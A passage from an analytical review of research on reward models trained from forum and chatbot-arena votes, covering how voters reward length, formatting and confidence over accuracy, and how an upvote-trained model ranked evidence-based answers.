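The table shows some of the findings. HH-RLHF is a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, and PRISM is a project in which recruited participants rated chatbots, often on controversial subjects.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 |
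| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refusal of the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Compliance with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
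| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |

The Reddit effects are moderate, and they should not be added together, because each comes from its own regression and an answer that tells a joke is probably also informal. They also cover only clear wins, because the researchers kept pairs in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and twice as many as the loser.

For several features, Reddit and arena voters had the opposite preference to participants in the other projects. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and the arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas in PRISM informality had the largest negative effect of all the features compared. Some of this disagreement may come from the questions, since a joke suits a casual Reddit thread better than a conversation about abortion, a subject that PRISM participants were encouraged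 to discuss. The labels still conflict when a developer mixes the datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture learns contradictory preferences about tone unless it can distinguish the settings.

Refusal had the largest effect on votes in the arena. Many of the refused requests were for toxic material, and voters usually chose the answer that supplied it. Movva and colleagues later tried to correct for this by reversing the labels on some of these pairs of answers.

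The Reddit results provide little evidence about factual accuracy, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, and kept ambiguous cases. On the remaining questions, an anecdote may be exactly what the person asking wanted, and an unqualified recommendation may be more useful than a list of considerations. The results therefore show that confidence and informality win votes where accuracy is hard to define, but not that voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. A reward model could still apply the same preferences to questions where accuracy matters.

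In Community Alignment, for example, a dataset in which annotators compared answers written to express different values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to mark down mentions of sustainability in answers to questions about the environment.

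Votes also can't show how much voters value a feature when the answers don't differ in it, as when neither comment cites a source. The Stanford team whose Reddit data Movva and colleagues used warned that most comments cite none. Reddit votes may therefore give a reward model few chances to learn that evidence is good, even if every voter thinks so.

### How much does correctness count?

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, included factual correctness among the traits they compared with arena votes. They took 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which answer in each pair showed more of a trait. They then calculated

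$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}.$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer has more of the trait than the other. Cohen's kappa, $\kappa$, measures how much votes agree with the trait beyond chance. It is 1 if voters always choose the answer with more of the trait and 0 if they choose it half the time. Strength runs from −1 to 1.

Voters most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Conciseness (−0.09), an evasive tone (−0.07) and admitting limitations or uncertainty (−0.05) were associated with losing.

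Formatting can have a higher strength than correctness even if voters care more about correctness, because answers may differ in formatting more often. Suppose two answers differ in correctness in 25% of pairs, and voters choose the more correct one in 70% of those pairs. Kappa for correctness is then 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and strength is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If answers differ in formatting in 90% of pairs, and voters choose the better-formatted one in 59.5% of those pairs, kappa for formatting is only 0.19, but strength is 0.17.

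The measure is still informative about training because a reward model learns from all the pairs together, so a weak preference that appears in most of them can shape it as much as a strong preference that appears in a few. Gemini's judgements of correctness may contain errors, which would make voters look less concerned with correctness than they are. As Findeis and colleagues point out, strength is no better than a regression coefficient at revealing causes. Unlike the regressions above, it also does not hold length constant.

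### Do paid annotators do better?

Developers could solve the problem by paying and instructing annotators if it came from relying on untrained volunteers. Rosset and colleagues hired annotators through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, at $15 an hour or more to check whether their artificial training pairs matched human preferences. The annotators were given written guidelines for choosing answers that were useful, relevant, truthful, thorough and grounded in reliable sources that supported the claims. They had to choose one answer and could not declare a tie. GPT-4 judged the same kinds of pair for comparison.

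ChatGPT wrote several of the answers, including open-book answers that used passages from a web search and closed-book answers that did not. To make a false answer, it split an open-book answer into separate claims, altered each one so that it still sounded plausible, and joined them up again.

| Answer expected to win | Other answer | Pairs | Annotators chose the expected winner | GPT-4 chose the expected winner |
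|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most upvoted human answer | Worst human answer | 134 | 79.1% | 94.0% |
| Most upvoted human answer | Answer to a related question | 422 | 73.9% | 93.1% |
| Open-book | Closed-book | 556 | 57.4% | 71.2% |
| Most upvoted human answer | Believable false answer | 556 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Closed-book | Believable false answer | 556 | 71.9% | 89.7% |
| Open-book | Believable false answer | 556 | 74.5% | 93.2% |
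| Written from relevant evidence | Written from irrelevant evidence | 200 | 89.0% | 91.6% |

The annotators preferred open-book answers to closed-book ones only 57.4% of the time. Rosset and colleagues examined these cases and found that ChatGPT could often answer well without the search results. They suspect that Stack Exchange questions need little outside evidence, or that ChatGPT had already trained on the site. If they are right, the two answers were often about equally good, so a figure near 50% doesn't mean the annotators judged badly, and this comparison is a poor measure of how much people value evidence.

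The result for relevant and irrelevant evidence fits this explanation, since annotators had a clear preference when the evidence made an obvious difference. But the test was easy because ChatGPT had to write the losing answers using only the irrelevant passages, so a reader could often spot the problem without checking any facts.

The believable false answers are a better test of accuracy, and the annotators did worse on them, choosing the false answer over the most upvoted human answer 39% of the time. ChatGPT's writing style may explain part of this, because in another comparison the annotators preferred its ordinary closed-book answers to the most upvoted human ones 57.2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much. On its scale, the closed-book answer leads the human answer by 0.29 points and the false one by 0.94. The human answer should then lead the false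 one by 0.65 points and win 66% of the time, not far from the observed 61.0%. The annotators seem to have noticed many of the errors but rated the false answers higher than they otherwise would have because of the way ChatGPT writes.

Inattention probably played a part too. In 26% of cases, the annotators preferred an answer to a different question over the site's most upvoted answer to the question asked. GPT-4 did so in 7% of cases.

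Rosset and colleagues removed any type of pair from their training data if annotators chose the expected winner less than 70% of the time. This rule excluded direct comparisons of open-book with closed-book answers and of human with false answers. The results show that pay and detailed instructions are not enough to make people choose the true answer reliably. They do not show whether the annotators were better or worse than Stack Exchange voters, who never saw the ChatGPT answers.

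Findeis and colleagues compare the groups more fairly using MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each of 10,000 pairs. Experts rewarded verbosity and formatting slightly less than non-experts did. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts, while formatting had a strength of 0.22 to 0.23 among experts and 0.25 to 0.26 among non-experts. GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same pairs, rewarded both traits more than any human group did, so replacing the human judges with it would not have removed the preference for long, formatted answers.

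### Why longer answers win

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) offers a possible reason why careful people reward length. It reanalyses the ratings of 1,396 crowdworkers in PRISM. The participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality and helpfulness, then rated up to four answers to each of their own questions from 1 to 100. The analysis compares answers to the same question and adjusts for which chatbot wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

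Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the question was associated with 3.69 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusal language with 2.14 fewer. Phrases of caution made almost no difference (0.05), so these participants did not rate answers lower for caveats as such. The association with length persisted, at 1.84 points, in later turns of the conversation. Differences between chatbots cannot explain that result, because participants were then comparing two answers from the same chatbot.

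Participants also rated the answer they had chosen on each of the seven qualities, and they rated longer answers as more factual. Perceived factuality was almost unrelated to the density of numbers and names, which the researchers had intended as a rough measure of informative content. This suggests that people who want accuracy may reward length because a longer answer looks better informed. However, Chen and colleagues did not check the facts, so they cannot rule out that longer answers really were more informative.

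Some participants wanted more detail. Using text-matching rules, the researchers found that 24% had asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7% for a shorter one, though a manual check suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings, so the preference for longer answers is at least partly deliberate. The answers were also short by current standards, because they came from late-2023 chatbots with a cap on length. Half had 57 words or fewer. A preference for 100 words over 50 is reasonable for many questions, but a reward model that learns it as a general rule may also score a 1,000-word answer above a 500-word one.

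## How does a model trained only on upvotes rank evidence-based answers?

Voters reward some features that have little to do with accuracy, so Rosset and colleagues tested in 2023 whether a reward model could still learn from votes to value good evidence. They trained a model on Stack Exchange upvotes alone and compared its choices with human judgements. The model usually scored answers written from search results above answers written without them. However, it also tended to score answers written from irrelevant passages above answers written from relevant ones, and on difficult research questions it agreed with human judges less often than chance.

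### The model and the test answers

The researchers started with Flan-T5 base, a language model with about 220 million parameters, which was small even for 2023. They trained it on 905,000 questions from 159 Stack Exchange sites, on subjects such as mathematics, cooking and aviation, with an average of 3.4 answers per question. Stack Overflow and the mathematics site would have dominated the data, so the researchers sampled 97,646 questions from each. They trained the model for 16,000 steps, just under one pass through the data. The paper's other models, which also learned from artificial comparisons, trained for the same number of steps, so they had no advantage from extra training.

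The reward model's input can include evidence passages along with the question and answer, so the researchers could test whether it evaluated answers better when given the sources. The upvote data contained no evidence passages.

ChatGPT wrote the answers for the two main evidence tests. The first test compared open-book answers, which had to cite their search passages by number, with closed-book ones. The second compared answers that used passages relevant to the question with answers that used irrelevant passages. These passages came from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions and web documents with relevance labels.

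Rosset and colleagues list about 4,800 test questions for each comparison. They give MS MARCO as the source of both sets in one table, but Stack Exchange as the source of the open-book pairs in the main text. If there was one pair per question, the margin of error would be at most 1.4 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the results.

### Scores with and without the evidence

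The table shows how often the upvote-only model gave the expected winner the higher score. The last column shows how often paid annotators chose the same answer, in separate samples of 52 to 556 pairs. In the last two rows, ChatGPT merged a question's two most upvoted human answers into one.

| Expected winner | Other answer | Upvote-only model | Same model, shown the relevant passages | Annotators |
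|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book | Closed-book | 70.0% | 64.0% | 57.4% |
| Written from relevant evidence | Written from irrelevant evidence | 30.9% | 19.4% | 89.0% |
| Merged answer | Most upvoted human answer | 25.7% | – | 80.3% |
| Merged answer | Second most upvoted human answer | 34.9% | – | 82.7% |

In the first row, the model favoured open-book answers more often than the annotators did, which rules out a simple penalty for evidence, although the two groups of questions may differ. An example from the paper suggests why the model favoured these answers. Asked whether a seven-day working week hurts productivity, ChatGPT wrote a closed-book answer that said research was limited and more was needed. The open-book answer cited a Stanford study in which productivity fell sharply beyond 50 hours a week, and a World Health Organization study linking long hours to strokes. Forum voters could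 easily prefer the open-book answer for its specific facts, and a reward model could learn to favour studies and figures without learning whether they support the conclusion.

The second test is harder to pass that way, because ChatGPT was told to cite passages in both answers. The model gave the higher score to the answer with irrelevant evidence in 69.1% of pairs. But the instructions for the two answers also differed. ChatGPT was told to make the relevant-evidence answer useful, thorough, well structured and concise, and to use only what the passages stated in the other. The model may therefore have been responding partly to style, though its choice was still usually wrong by the annotators' standards.

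Accuracy fell in both tests when the model was shown the relevant passages, even though they make it easier to see that one answer reports them and the other omits or contradicts them. The average score of an open-book answer dropped by 0.18 when its own evidence appeared in the input. The margin loss requires a lead of that size when one answer has about 1.5 times as many votes as the other. The irrelevant-evidence answers also lost 0.06 points on average when the relevant passages appeared, but since accuracy fell, the relevant-evidence answers presumably lost more.

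Another test used answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that browsed the web before answering. Both answers in each pair drew on retrieved pages, and people had chosen the better one. On the 17,622 pairs with a clear preference, the upvote-only model agreed with people 51.1% of the time. That is slightly more than chance would explain but of no practical use, since always choosing the longer answer matched people's choice 56.7% of the time. The preferred answers were only slightly longer, averaging 137 words against 127.

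Even the best model in the paper that had not trained on WebGPT data reached only 61.3% on these pairs. The WebGPT result therefore shows that training on upvotes barely helped the model choose between two answers with sources, but it doesn't show that the model tends to rank the worse answer higher.

### A reversed ranking on research questions

Rosset and colleagues also collected 500 questions that call for evidence and analysis and have no single right answer, such as when cover crops reduce nitrate leaching or what keeps women out of technology jobs. They produced seven answers to each question. Four were closed-book answers from GPT-4, ChatGPT, Vicuna 13B (a small open chatbot) and text-davinci-003 (an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT). The other three used web searches:

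- GPT-4 wrote a draft, searched for evidence on its claims and rewrote the answer with citations.
- Vicuna improved its answer in small steps, while a reward model selected which search results to show it.
- GPT-4 corrected the errors in Vicuna's search-based answer.

At least three annotators judged each pair the researchers selected, and the majority decided the winner. The upvote-only model scored the winner higher in 38.3% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement ranged from 28.0% to 44.8% across the nine pairings of answer types. It was lowest for GPT-4 against ChatGPT, where annotators preferred GPT-4 94.0% of the time, so the model must have scored ChatGPT higher in at least 66% of those pairs.

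A result this far below chance means the scores contained information about quality, but better answers tended to get lower scores. Reversing every choice would have given 61.7% agreement. GPT-4 reached 65.4% as a judge that could see all the answers to a question at once.

The researchers then ranked all seven answers to each question by score and summarised the rankings with the mean reciprocal rank. An answer earns 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on down to 1/7, and the mean is taken over all questions. An answer type that came first on half the questions and third on the other half would have a mean reciprocal rank of (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67. If the order were random, every type would average

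$$\frac{1}{7}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15+\frac16+\frac17\right) \approx 0.37.$$

| Answer type | Used web search | Ranked by GPT-4 | Ranked by the upvote-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 correcting Vicuna | Yes | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 with search | Yes | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Vicuna with search | Yes | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Vicuna | No | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT | No | 0.21 | 0.33 |
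| text-davinci-003 | No | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.86 (−1 would be an exact reversal). The upvote-only model put text-davinci-003 first and the three GPT-4 answer types last. GPT-4 may favour its own writing, so its ranking is not an independent standard, but the annotators also preferred GPT-4's closed-book answers to every type they compared them with. The annotators did not judge text-davinci-003, so its last place in the first ranking depends on GPT-4's judgement, although ChatGPT also placed it joint last when it ranked the same answers.

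The upvote-only model ranked search-based and closed-book answers in the opposite order from annotators for both Vicuna and GPT-4. Annotators preferred Vicuna's search-based answers 59.5% of the time, but the model ranked the closed-book ones higher. With GPT-4, annotators preferred the closed-book answers 74.4% of the time, but the model ranked the search-based ones slightly higher. Since the model ranked the answers with sources higher in only one of the two cases, a consistent preference for or against evidence does not explain the reversal.

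The annotators had good reasons to mark down GPT-4's search-based answers. At least one annotator flagged irrelevant material in 23.6% of them, compared with 6.0% of the closed-book answers, and inaccuracies in 8.4%, compared with 2.4%.

### No off-topic answers in the training data

Rosset and colleagues suspect three causes: Stack Exchange lacks irrelevant answers, human and machine writing differ in style, and the votes are noisy. The absence of evidence passages from training and the model's small size may also be causes.

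To see why irrelevant answers matter, suppose the score has two parts,

$$f(x,y) = g(y) + h(x,y),$$

where $g(y)$ is the general appeal of the text and $h(x,y)$ is how well it fits the question. Nearly every answer on Stack Exchange addresses the question above it, so $h$ is about the same for both answers in a training pair. It then cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other. The votes teach the model about $g$ and very little about $h$. *RRM* (2024) identifies the same weakness in reward-model training generally: the usual method cannot separate signals that depend on the question from artifacts that belong to the answer alone.

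The ranking test on held-out Stack Exchange questions supports this explanation. For each question, the model ranked about four real answers to it alongside about 40 related-question answers, which are real answers to similar questions. The most upvoted answer had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.31. That is better than the 0.10 or so that a random order would give and the 0.15 from sorting by length, but the model still often ranked an answer to the wrong question first. The figure rose to 0.64 when the researchers added related-question answers to the training data as losing answers.

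Failing this test is weaker evidence about the model's preferences than it may seem. When the researchers built training pairs from answers to related questions, they sampled those answers in proportion to upvotes so that they would resemble popular answers in length, style and use of links. If the test answers also resemble popular answers, a model that has learned only what popular answers look like has no basis for scoring them low. Some of them may even be better written than the real answers.

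But indifference to relevance does not explain the other results. A model indifferent to relevance would score about 50% on the relevant-evidence test if the two answers were otherwise equally appealing, so something else must have favoured the irrelevant answers to bring the figure down to 30.9%. Indifference explains even less on the research questions, where all seven answers attempted the same question. Agreement with the judges fell slightly, to 34.2%, after the answers from related questions were added to the training data.

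Other reward models can also rank answers without much help from the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied models that score solutions to mathematics problems. A chatbot averaged 64.4% on four mathematics tests. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised this to 66.5%, or to 66.1% when the researchers deleted the question from the reward model's input. A worked solution usually repeats the important parts of the problem, which may be why deleting the question made so little difference. The scores changed more when they attached the wrong question or changed the numbers in the right one, so the reward models did respond to a mismatch between question and solution.

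General-purpose reward models appear to use the question more. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 between average scores and average human ratings across prompts. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The unusual input may explain part of the drop, but the result still suggests that reward models neglect the question because of particular training data, and that this is avoidable.

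### Differences in writing style

The upvote-only model learned from human writing but then scored text written by chatbots. The merged answers are the best evidence that this difference affected its scores. ChatGPT wrote them by combining the two most upvoted answers, so they shared much of their content with the human originals. Annotators preferred them to the most upvoted answer 80.3% of the time, but the model scored them higher only 25.7% of the time. ChatGPT may have dropped details that voters valued, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap, since annotators usually preferred the merged answers.

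Some reward models score machine writing higher than human writing. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, found this with an ordinary reward model and used its scores to detect machine-written text. When GPT-4 and people wrote from the same creative prompts, a randomly chosen GPT-4 text outscored a randomly chosen human one about 93% of the time. The researchers think this happens because developers train chatbots to produce text that people prefer, which pushes their scores above the human range. Whether a reward model favors human or machine writing therefore depends on what it learned from.

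This account might also explain the order of the seven machine-written answer types. If training on human preferences moves a chatbot's prose away from forum prose, text-davinci-003 may be closest to what Stack Exchange voters had read and GPT-4 furthest from it. The open-book result could also fit if specific facts and references make an answer read more like a good forum post. This is conjecture, because Rosset and colleagues did not measure how close each type was to forum writing. They also did not publish the lengths of the seven types, so a simpler feature, such as length, could be responsible.

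*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) gives another reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar text. It reports that reward models became less accurate whenever the questions or answers differed from the training data, and that they were overconfident about answers that were only somewhat unfamiliar. Chatbot answers to forum-style questions may fall into this category.

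On unfamiliar text, the model can consistently prefer the worse answer simply because it relies on one feature that happens to be more common in weaker chatbots' answers. The nine results below 50% involve only six answer types, so they should not count as nine independent confirmations.

### Noise, missing passages and model size

Noise in the votes could help explain the 51.1% on WebGPT pairs, but it is a weak explanation for the results below 50%. As in the earlier example of flipped labels, random errors shrink the better answer's lead but do not reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong. To produce the 30.9% and 38.3%, the votes would have to be wrong in a consistent direction, for example by favouring a casual, confident tone that GPT-4 uses less than forum writers do. Movva and colleagues found such a preference among Reddit voters, but it may not hold on Stack Exchange.

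The evidence passages may not have helped because the model had never trained on input with a block of web text between the question and the answer. The model was also poor at telling which passages were relevant, so it could hardly use them to check an answer. When it ranked about 1,000 passages for each MS MARCO question, the mean reciprocal rank of the relevant passage was 0.039, compared with 0.184 for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula.

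Confusion alone should push accuracy towards 50%, though. Accuracy did move that way in the open-book test, from 70.0% to 64.0%, but in the relevant-evidence test it fell further below 50%, from 30.9% to 19.4%. The model may score the combined text lower when the answer repeats the passages it was written from, whereas an answer written from other passages adds something new. Nobody tested this, and the passages cannot explain the 30.9%, because the model had not seen any at that point.

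The model's small size is probably not the main cause. The StackLLaMA reward model, which also learned from Stack Exchange, is about 30 times as large, yet it ranked the most upvoted answer slightly lower than the small model did in the test with related-question answers (0.27 against 0.31). It did better on WebGPT pairs, at 56.1%, but still scored just below the rule of choosing the longer answer. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differ in their training methods, and the researchers did not report StackLLaMA's results on the relevant-evidence test. Stronger evidence is that the small model chose the relevant-evidence answer more than 90% of the time after training on suitable comparisons, so it evidently had enough capacity to learn the preference.

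No single explanation fits every result. Off-topic answers explain the errors with related questions, and style explains the results for merged answers and perhaps the reversed ranking. The relevant-evidence result probably requires both explanations, because a model that ignores relevance can rank answers by style.

### How far the results apply

The upvote-only results come from one small model. Rosset and colleagues give a single figure for each test and did not repeat the training from different random starting points. Two models trained on the same votes can differ most on text unlike their training data, where the votes do little to determine the scores. A second run might therefore have produced a weaker reversal on the research questions, or none.

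The votes also came from one network of sites, where much of the material is technical, and the model's training transferred unevenly to Reddit. When ranking a question's real answers among answers to related questions, the model scored 0.24 on a history forum but only 0.11 on Explain Like I'm Five, where a random order would score about 0.09. A model trained on Reddit votes, or on arena votes between two chatbots, could make different mistakes.

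The answer generators are also old. In 2023, an open-book answer was often a chatbot's summary of a few numbered passages, and text-davinci-003 was still a reasonable comparison. Current chatbots search repeatedly, read whole pages and write in a different style, so the figures for particular answer types should not be applied to them. The relevance problem is less dated, because forum data still contains few off-topic answers.

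Finally, Rosset and colleagues scored only finished answers and left reinforcement learning outside the scope of the paper, so the experiment does not show how a chatbot would change if a developer trained it to raise these scores.

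## Does more voting data remove the fault?

The reward model of Rosset and colleagues had only 220 million parameters, so its errors might come from its small size and limited training rather than from the votes. The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from WorldPM, in which Wang and colleagues trained three reward models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, on their 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. As the number of votes grew, all three became better at spotting planted errors and off-topic answers, and their choices depended less on answer length. But they did not get closer to people's overall preferences, and none of the tests measured whether an answer's sources support its claims.

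### Stack Exchange, Quora and Reddit compared

Wang and colleagues first trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. The table shows how often each version chose the expected answer, where guessing would give 50%. RM-Bench is a benchmark of answer pairs on chat, code, mathematics and safety.

| Training votes | Arena votes | Questions with checkable answers | RM-Bench |
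|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics site only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 60.7% |

Reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes scored about 12 points higher on RM-Bench than models trained on the same number of pairs from the other forums. The forum seems to matter more than the subject, since votes on mathematics alone worked about as well as votes from the whole network. Wang and colleagues suspect that strict moderation helps by removing replies with little substance. Their RM-Bench scores are not comparable with most published ones because the team left out the benchmark's restyled answers, some of which give the worse answer the more attractive format.

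The quality of the labels explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues scored the Quora pairs with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and deleted every pair in which the losing answer scored higher. Training on the rest raised the RM-Bench score from 60.9% to 74.4%. The same filter raised the Stack Exchange score only from 72.5% to 73.5%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue against filtering, because the new model then learns the filtering model's preferences along with the voters'.

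### What improves with scale

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets as the number of training pairs grew.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted factual errors; off-topic or incomplete answers | Steady gains | Steady gains | Steady gains |
| Questions with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics | No gains | Weak gains on two sets, worse results on harder ones | Gains throughout |
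| Overall preferences of arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4 | No gains | No gains | No gains |

The gains in the first row followed a power law, so each doubling of the votes cut the loss by roughly the same percentage. Further progress therefore needs ever larger amounts of data.

The improvement on off-topic answers is surprising, because Stack Exchange contains few of them. It may have occurred because weak answers often miss part of the question, and a large language model can already distinguish relevant from irrelevant text well enough to learn from these milder cases. Model size therefore looks like a more plausible cause of the 2023 errors than the comparison with StackLLaMA suggested. In 2021, Askell and colleagues similarly found that, with 500 pairs in the final training stage, earlier training on forum data helped only models above about one billion parameters.

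In the 72-billion-parameter run, the training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. They saw this in only one run, so it may not recur.

### Reliance on length

To measure how much a model's choices depended on length, Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For a pair of answers A and B, one variable records whether the model prefers A, and the other records whether A is longer. Then

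$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}},$$

where $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs with two yeses, $n_{10}$ the number with a yes followed by a no, and so on. A dot stands for either value, so $n_{1\cdot}$ counts all the pairs in which the model prefers A. The coefficient is 1 if the model always chooses the longer answer and 0 if its choices are unrelated to length. If A and B are in random order, $\phi = 2q - 1$, where $q$ is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the longer answer.

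On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, longer answers tended to win more votes, but the models favoured them more strongly than the voters did. This excess shrank as the models and the training data grew. Markdown formatting showed the same pattern with weaker correlations.

Early in training, a model agreed with voters in 82% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Suppose voters preferred the longer answer 60% of the time, which gives a phi of 0.20. The model would then choose the longer answer in 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43% = 66% of pairs, for a phi of 0.33. With further training, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose slowly on the second, because the model learned the common pattern first and the exceptions later.

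This also carried over to chatbot answers. When WorldPM models picked the best of 256 answers to each question, they chose shorter answers on average as training went on, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues measured only length and Markdown, so the models may still depend on other surface features, such as a confident tone or the number of citations.

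More votes can correct a model that favours length more than its voters do, but they can't remove the voters' own preference for length. If a share $p$ of voters prefers one answer to another, a perfectly trained Bradley-Terry model scores that answer $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ higher. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a shared liking for one style moves $p$ from 0.50 to 0.53. The model learns to score that style 0.12 points higher, and more votes only make this estimate more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this shift to illustrate why reward models tolerate random labelling errors better than systematic ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly concludes that a reward model with unlimited data and capacity would still learn a bias towards agreeing with the user if the labellers shared it.

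Like the regressions on arena votes, phi cannot show how much of the voters' preference for length is justified.

### Are the arena voters wrong?

WorldPM's lack of progress on overall preferences has several possible explanations. One is overconfidence, which can raise a model's loss without making its judgement worse. Suppose a model agrees with 63% of votes and gives its preferred answer a 1-point lead every time. Its average loss is 0.68. If the leads grow to 2 points and its choices stay the same, the loss rises to 0.87.

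Wang and colleagues argue mainly that arena users and GPT-4 reward long, formatted answers, so a model that relies less on length will agree with them less. To test this, they fitted a regression like the one for Search Arena, but replaced the chatbots' strengths with the difference between the two reward scores and used length and Markdown as the features. The regression also rescales the scores, which should correct for overconfidence. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on arena votes, as the style explanation predicts. But more training votes still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

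The WorldPM paper criticises the arena labels, using three examples from the test set. In one, a user asked whether $a+c$ always divides $b+d$ when $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. The user voted for a false proof over an answer with a correct counterexample, while WorldPM scored the counterexample higher. In another, the user voted for code that could not work. The third pair contained too little information to judge.

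Such mistakes are a good reason not to treat arena votes as the truth, but they do not explain the lack of progress. As in the earlier example of flipped labels, random errors make progress look smaller but do not hide it: with 30% of labels wrong, an improvement from 70% to 80% would appear as one from 58% to 62%. To cancel the improvement, arena users would have to consistently disagree with what WorldPM learns from Stack Exchange. Saying that the arena users are wrong in those cases is circular, because it assumes that WorldPM's preferences are the right standard. Three chosen examples cannot settle who is right; experts would need to judge a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer WorldPM scored higher.

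WorldPM's agreement with trained annotators did not increase as its training data grew. Careless voting and a preference for long answers are unlikely to fully explain this, because the annotators followed written guidelines, several of them judged each answer, and correcting for style barely changed the results.

Wang and colleagues also treat the two groups of voters differently. When Stack Exchange votes contradict a strong reward model, they regard the votes as genuine preferences that training should reconcile. When arena votes contradict WorldPM, they question the votes. Either view may be right, but the paper gives no independent reason to accept the Stack Exchange votes and question the arena votes.

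### Do the gains survive further training?

Wang and colleagues also trained their models further on three existing preference datasets and compared them with models that had skipped the Stack Exchange stage. The table shows how accurately the models spotted planted factual errors, without correction for style.

| Later dataset | 7 billion, without votes | 7 billion, with votes | 72 billion, without votes | 72 billion, with votes |
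|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 51.9% | 65.1% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 57.4% | 66.7% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 57.0% | 66.7% | 77.1% | 75.6% |

At 7 billion parameters, the votes added 9 to 13 points, but only 0.4 to 3.9 points when the evaluation corrected for length and Markdown. The votes apparently helped the smaller model mainly by making it depend less on those features. That is still useful, because chatbot training uses the uncorrected scores.

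At 72 billion parameters, training on the votes did not improve the scores. The small declines are probably chance, because the percentages fit a test set of 258 pairs, on which the largest difference would be four pairs. The later datasets had largely overwritten the largest WorldPM model's ability on this test. It scored about 90% before the later training and between 79% and 85% afterwards, even with the correction for style, which is close to the scores of models never trained on the votes.

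Model size had a larger effect than the votes. Among models trained without the Stack Exchange stage, the larger one scored 14 to 26 points higher.

Other gains lasted better, especially when the later dataset was small. On pairs where the wrong answer looks good or is off topic, the votes raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76.3% to 85.8% when the later dataset was HelpSteer2, but lowered it from 83.2% to 81.9% when it was RLHFlow. On code, the votes added 8.1 points with HelpSteer2 and 0.9 with RLHFlow. Askell and colleagues had also found that forum votes helped less when the final stage had more data.

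### Later tests and later models

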